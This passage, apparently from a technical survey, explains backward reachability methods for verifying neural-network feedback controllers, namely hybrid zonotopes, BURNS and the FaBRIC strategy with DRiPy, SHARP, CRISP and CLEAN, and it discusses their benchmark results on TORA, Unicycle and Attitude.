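The cause was how the network represented angles. Headings ran from 0 to $2\pi$, and both ends of that range point right. The network learned to output a heading near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near $2\pi$ just below it. A ReLU network is continuous, so somewhere in between it must output $\pi$, which sends the robot left. According to Rober and colleagues, headings from $-\pi$ to $\pi$ would have moved the flaw to the left of the obstacle, where the backward sets would have reached the starting region.

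### Exact sets with hybrid zonotopes

When the dynamics are linear, a different way of writing down sets avoids both the relaxation and the boxes. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, add two ingredients to the zonotopes from the section on robustness: variables that can only be −1 or 1, and linear equations that tie the variables together. A hybrid zonotope is a set

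$$Z=\{c+G^c\xi+G^b\eta \;:\; \xi\in[-1,1]^{n_g},\;\; \eta\in\{-1,1\}^{n_b},\;\; A^c\xi+A^b\eta=b\}.$$

Each choice of $\eta$ gives one polytope, which may be empty, so $n_b$ binary variables can describe a union of up to $2^{n_b}$ polytopes. For example, the two-part preimage $[-2,-1]\cup[1,2]$ of the absolute-value network is $\{1.5\eta+0.5\xi\}$.

The graph of a ReLU over a bounded interval consists of two line segments, and one binary variable can select between them. Combining the neurons layer by layer gives an exact description of all pairs $(x,u)$ with $u=\pi(x)$. To step back from a target $\mathcal T$, Zhang, Zhang and Xu add equations that constrain $Ax+Bu$ to lie in $\mathcal T$ and keep only the $x$ part of each pair. The backward set is again a hybrid zonotope, so the step can be repeated. Each neuron adds one binary variable, six continuous variables and five equations per time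 step.

This makes the sets quick to construct. For a learned pendulum model with 12 neurons, constructing 50 backward sets took 0.9 seconds, compared with 70 seconds for the same sets using Vincent and Schwager's marching algorithm. But the marching algorithm lists every polytope, whereas the hybrid zonotope describes them only implicitly. The five-step set has 60 binary variables, which allow about $10^{18}$ combinations of values, and only 31 of these correspond to a polytope.

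Checking whether the set overlaps the starting region can take much longer than computing the set. The check is a mixed-integer program, and its number of binary variables grows with the number of neurons times the number of steps. For a double integrator whose controller has hidden layers of ten and five neurons, computing five sets took 0.007 seconds, while the safety checks took 0.56 seconds and involved up to 85 binary variables, including those for the control limits. The checks proved the system safe, whereas BReach-LP and ReBReach-LP, with their default settings, both raised a false alarm.

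Letting the binary variables take any value between −1 and 1 turns the check into a linear program, but it also fills in the gaps between the polytopes. In the absolute-value example, the set becomes all of $[-2,2]$.

*Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (2023) extends the approach to nonlinear dynamics and to activation functions other than ReLU. The backward sets become over-approximations because a finite union of polytopes cannot match a general curve exactly. A refinement step tightens them.

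### States that may reach a target and states that must

So far each state has had exactly one successor. Wind, sensor noise and errors in the model all add uncertainty, which engineers represent as a disturbance $\varepsilon$ that can take any value in a known set. A state $x$ then has a whole set $N(x)$ of possible successors, and the preimage of a target $\mathcal T$ splits into two:

$$\text{may reach: } N(x)\cap\mathcal T\neq\emptyset,\qquad\qquad \text{must reach: } N(x)\subseteq\mathcal T.$$

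The one-neuron loop from the section on control loops multiplies positive states by 1.5. With an added disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1 and a target of $[\tfrac12,1]$, a state $x$ may reach the target if $1.5x$ lies between 0.4 and 1.1, so the may-reach set is about $[0.27,0.73]$. A state is certain to reach the target if $1.5x$ lies between 0.6 and 0.9, so the must-reach set is $[0.4,0.6]$.

If the target is an obstacle and an engineer checks only the must-reach set, they would judge the state 0.7 safe because it lies outside that set. Yet a disturbance of −0.1 moves it to 0.95, inside the obstacle. If the target is a goal and the engineer relies on the may-reach set, they would conclude that 0.7 reaches the goal, although with no disturbance it moves to 1.05 and misses.

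Avoiding an obstacle requires an over-approximation of the may-reach set, and guaranteeing arrival requires an under-approximation of the must-reach set. An over-approximation of the must-reach set is not enough for avoidance. For example, the interval $[0.35,0.65]$ is a valid one but leaves out 0.7. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, call over-approximations outer sets and under-approximations inner sets.

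### Growing safe balls around sampled states

Under-approximations of backward reachable sets had existed for linear feedback loops since 2021, and *BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026) extended them to nonlinear loops. It draws on robustness verification, which finds how much an image can change before a classifier's output changes.

As the 2025 preprint of *BURNS* describes, the algorithm samples a state $x_d$ that reaches the goal after $k$ steps. A mixed-integer program then looks for the nearest state that misses:

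$$\epsilon^*=\min\{\,\|x-x_d\| \;:\; x \text{ ends outside the goal after } k \text{ steps}\,\}.$$

Every state closer than $\epsilon^*$ to the sample reaches the goal, so the ball of that radius around the sample is an inner set. Repeating this for many samples gives a union of balls, which need not be convex.

The program uses an enclosure of the dynamics, which contains every real trajectory and some impossible ones. The impossible trajectories may miss the goal, so including them can only shrink the ball. In the one-neuron loop without a disturbance, a ball around 0.5 has radius 1/6 and covers the whole backward set $[\tfrac13,\tfrac23]$. If the enclosure is off by up to 0.1 in either direction, the radius falls to 0.1 and the ball is $[0.4,0.6]$. This is the same must-reach set as before, because an error in the enclosure has the same effect as a disturbance.

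The guarantee depends on solving the minimisation fully. A solver that stops early may return a state that misses the goal but is not the nearest such state, so a ball whose radius is the distance to that state could contain failures. Using the solver's proven lower bound on the distance as the radius avoids this.

Sidrane and Tumova check whether the starting region lies inside the union of the balls for all time steps up to the horizon to prove that a system reaches its goal. Different starting states may therefore reach the goal at different times.

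### Refining outer sets in FaBRIC

FaBRIC (Forward and Backward Reachability Integration for Certification) computes both kinds of set and combines them with an ordinary forward analysis. An earlier paper on the same strategy, *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), noted that no scalable algorithm could compute the backward sets directly.

FaBRIC encloses the dynamics function between a lower and an upper surface. To build them, it places points in the operating region and sets a lower and an upper value at each. It then connects the points into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and interpolates both values across each one. The true function must lie between the two surfaces everywhere. Akinwande and colleagues describe this polyhedral enclosure as less precise than HyBReach-MILP's representation but easier to scale.

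To step back from a target $\mathcal T$, a mixed-integer program finds the lowest and highest value of each coordinate of $x$ subject to

$$x'=x+(y+u+\varepsilon)\,\delta,\qquad x\in D,\qquad x'\in\mathcal T,$$

where $y$ lies in the enclosure of the dynamics at $x$, $u$ is the network's output and $\delta$ is the length of a time step. No control limits appear. The search starts from the whole operating region $D$ instead, so the first box is usually very loose.

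Akinwande and colleagues tighten it with DRiPy, which extends DRIP's domain refinement from linear to nonlinear loops. DRiPy replaces $D$ with the new box, rebuilds the enclosures over it and solves the programs again. It stops when a round shrinks the volume by less than about 1 per cent, or after ten rounds.

Suppose the next state is $x^2$, the operating region is $[0,2]$ and the obstacle is $[0,\tfrac14]$. The true backward set is then $[0,0.5]$. The tangent to $x^2$ at the midpoint of the region, $2x-1$, bounds $x^2$ from below. Any state that leads into the obstacle must therefore satisfy $2x-1\le\tfrac14$, so $x\le0.625$. Repeating the step with the tangent at the midpoint of $[0,0.625]$ lowers the limit to 0.556. A third round gives no improvement, and getting closer to 0.5 requires a lower bound with more than one linear piece.

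To handle several time steps, DRiPy can solve one step at a time, but the errors of successive boxes accumulate. It can also put copies of the network and the dynamics for all the steps into one program. This is tighter but much harder to solve, since five steps of a controller with 1,000 neurons involve 5,000 ReLUs. A hybrid version solves single steps first, then uses the resulting boxes as the domains in the larger program.

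The experiments used three benchmarks from an annual verification competition.

- **TORA** is a cart with an actuator. It has four state variables and runs for 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. The networks have three layers of 50, 100 or 200 neurons.
- **Unicycle** is a simple car with four state variables, and it runs for 50 steps of 0.2 seconds. The networks have one layer of 250, 500 or 1,000 neurons.
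- **Attitude** controls the orientation of an aircraft. It has six state variables and runs for 10 steps of 0.1 seconds. The networks have three layers of 32, 64 or 128 neurons.

All the proofs concern these discrete-time models, which differ somewhat from continuous motion. For example, if TORA's cart were not coupled to the actuator, it would swing with constant amplitude, but in the model its amplitude would grow by about 10 per cent over 20 steps. A disturbance term could cover such errors, but the disturbance is zero in the Attitude benchmark, and in Unicycle it affects only the speed, by a tiny amount.

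The next table gives the volume of the outer set five steps before the unsafe region, with the computation time.

| Benchmark and network | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy, no refinement | DRiPy, refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, small | 0.144 in 1.1 s | 0.167 in 1.6 s | 0.042 in 5.2 s |
| TORA, medium | 0.139 in 1.1 s | 0.157 in 2.6 s | 0.041 in 5.2 s |
| TORA, large | 0.144 in 1.4 s | 0.166 in 2.5 s | 0.042 in 6.7 s |
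| Unicycle, small | 1,840 in 5,501 s | 151 in 61 s | 40 in 1,898 s |
| Unicycle, medium | 1,700 in 4,981 s | 151 in 55 s | 42 in 125 s |
| Unicycle, large | 1,820 in 4,740 s | 151 in 101 s | 42 in 1,611 s |
| Attitude, small | 373,000 in 1,872 s | 25,700 in 78 s | 125 in 1,166 s |
| Attitude, medium | 373,000 in 1,903 s | 25,700 in 91 s | 125 in 1,060 s |
| Attitude, large | 373,000 in 2,257 s | 25,700 in 146 s | 125 in 627 s |

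On Attitude, HyBReach-MILP's set still fills 63 per cent of the operating region, so it excludes little, while the refined set fills about 0.02 per cent. Network size hardly affects the volumes, and the time does not rise steadily as the network grows.

Some of the gap comes from the time limit and other settings. Each solver call could take at most 900 seconds, and HyBReach-MILP often ran out of time. The solver then returned its best proven bound, which is valid but loose. On Attitude, Akinwande and colleagues also gave HyBReach-MILP a coarser enclosure than DRiPy because it timed out with the finer one. HyBReach-MILP also needed control limits, which they found by a parameter search. The factor of almost 3,000 on Attitude therefore applies only to this time limit and these settings. The table gives no exact volumes, so it does not show how close the refined sets are to the true ones.

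The printed operating region for Unicycle limits the speed to between −1 and 1, but the car starts at 1.5. This may be a misprint, since the unsafe region covers speeds from −2 to 2. If the printed limits are correct, the backward sets exclude the car's starting speed, so missing the starting region does not prove that the car is safe.

### Finding inner sets and certifying them

For a goal, FaBRIC searches the outer set for a large box whose successors all lie in the goal. It checks each candidate with a forward analysis that over-approximates the successors. If the over-approximation fits inside the goal, so do the real successors, and the candidate is an inner set. The search can therefore use samples and guesses without making the proof unsound. Akinwande and colleagues propose three ways to search.

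SHARP shrinks the outer box around its fixed centre, by a separate factor for each coordinate, until the forward check succeeds. Each trial requires another forward analysis.

CRISP spreads sample points evenly through the outer box and keeps those that reach the goal. It then finds a large box within their convex hull. This needs fewer forward checks, but if the backward set has a hole, the box may cover the hole and fail the forward check.

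CLEAN handles such shapes by searching for a large box that excludes every sample that misses the goal. Each of these samples adds binary variables, so the search is slower when there are many samples to exclude.

If a candidate from CRISP or CLEAN fails the forward check, it becomes the new region to sample from, for up to ten rounds. Both maximise the sum of the box's side lengths instead of its volume, which keeps the optimisation simple but can favour flat boxes. In a triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the largest sum is 3, for a box with no height, while a box measuring 1.5 by 0.5 would cover half of the triangle.

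The following table lists the volumes of inner sets five steps before the goal. A dash means the method returned no set with positive volume.

| Benchmark and network | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, small | 0.00064 in 33 s | 0.00002 in 7 s | 0.00038 in 9 s | 0.000002 in 7 s |
| TORA, medium | 0.00064 in 33 s | 0.00002 in 7 s | 0.00038 in 9 s | 0.000002 in 7 s |
| TORA, large | 0.00047 in 66 s | 0.00008 in 11 s | 0.00038 in 14 s | 0.000002 in 10 s |
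| Unicycle, small | – in 606 s | 0.006 in 158 s | 0.019 in 137 s | 0.017 in 50 s |
| Unicycle, medium | – in 1,524 s | 0.006 in 126 s | 0.034 in 117 s | 0.015 in 36 s |
| Unicycle, large | – in 1,001 s | 0.006 in 219 s | 0.009 in 191 s | 0.016 in 73 s |
| Attitude, small | – in 558 s | 0.00013 in 18,041 s | 0.00069 in 5,297 s | 0.00041 in 13,828 s |
| Attitude, medium | failed | 0.00013 in 18,528 s | 0.00067 in 5,724 s | 0.00045 in 14,280 s |
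| Attitude, large | failed | 0.00013 in 17,834 s | 0.00068 in 5,401 s | 0.00041 in 13,455 s |

BURNS computed the largest sets on TORA, between 1.2 and 1.7 times the volume of CRISP's, but took four to five times as long. It produced no usable sets on the harder benchmarks. Akinwande and colleagues had to reimplement BURNS from the paper, so the original code might do better.

BURNS struggled on Attitude partly because it had difficulty finding any state that reaches the goal. It drew up to 50 million samples from the operating region before memory ran out. If the true backward set were only as large as CRISP's inner set, that many random samples would have about a 6 per cent chance of including even one state from it. CRISP samples from the much smaller outer set.

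Even the successful inner sets are small. For Attitude, the goal set has volume 1, and CRISP's inner set has less than a thousandth of that. Computing it took about an hour and a half.

### Meeting between the start and the target

FaBRIC divides a horizon of $T$ steps into $F$ forward steps from the starting region and $B$ backward steps from the target. Let $R_t$ be the over-approximated forward set at step $t$. Write $I_B$ for the inner set $B$ steps before the goal, and $O_b$ for the outer set $b$ steps before the unsafe region $A$. The system is certain to reach the goal if

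$$R_F\subseteq I_B,$$

since every trajectory passes through $R_F$ at step $F$, and every state in $I_B$ must arrive $B$ steps later. It is certain to avoid the unsafe region if

$$R_t\cap A=\emptyset\;\text{ for } t=0,\dots,F \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_F\cap O_b=\emptyset\;\text{ for } b=0,\dots,B.$$

The first condition rules out a collision during the forward steps. The second rules out a collision $b$ steps after step $F$, because a trajectory that collided then would have to be in $O_b$ at step $F$.

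Akinwande and colleagues run at least three quarters of the steps forward because backward steps take more computation. The program for a backward step contains everything a forward step needs, including the network and the dynamics, and searches a larger region. Inner sets also require repeated forward checks. The experiments used 15 forward and 5 backward steps for TORA, 47 and 3 for Unicycle, and 8 and 2 for Attitude. How to choose the best split remains an open question.

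A mostly forward analysis loses some of the advantage backward analysis had in the example of the robot that could pass an obstacle on either side. If the robot passes the obstacle during the first three quarters of the horizon, FaBRIC's forward boxes could produce the same false alarm.

The last table compares FaBRIC, using refined DRiPy and CRISP, with a leading forward method used alone. The forward method can prove both safety and arrival in one run, while FaBRIC needs a separate run for each.

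| Benchmark and network | Forward only, both properties | FaBRIC, arrival | FaBRIC, safety | FaBRIC, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, small | 2.0 s | 10.9 s | 6.4 s | 17.3 s |
| TORA, medium | 2.2 s | 10.1 s | 6.6 s | 16.7 s |
| TORA, large | 3.3 s | 16.7 s | 8.9 s | 25.6 s |
| Unicycle, small | 1,303 s | 281 s | 292 s | 573 s |
| Unicycle, medium | 1,158 s | 261 s | 260 s | 521 s |
| Unicycle, large | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s | 793 s |
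| Attitude, small | 6,980 s | 8,365 s | 4,001 s | 12,366 s |
| Attitude, medium | 5,823 s | 7,350 s | 3,459 s | 10,808 s |
| Attitude, large | 7,223 s | 10,659 s | 4,182 s | 14,841 s |

FaBRIC was clearly faster than the forward method only on Unicycle, where it proved both properties 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast. On Attitude, it was faster if only the safety proof was needed, but took about twice as long to prove both properties. If each FaBRIC time includes its own forward steps, the totals count those steps twice, and reusing them would narrow the gap.

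The Unicycle result is surprising because replacing only three of the 50 forward steps with backward steps cut the time for one property by more than three quarters. The speedup may come from how FaBRIC groups its forward steps. It solves the remaining 47 in four blocks of ten and a final block of seven, and a program that covers seven steps can be far easier to solve than one that covers ten. A forward-only run that ended with a block of seven and then a block of three might therefore gain much of the same speedup. Akinwande and colleagues do not report such a run, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of backward analysis from that of shorter blocks.
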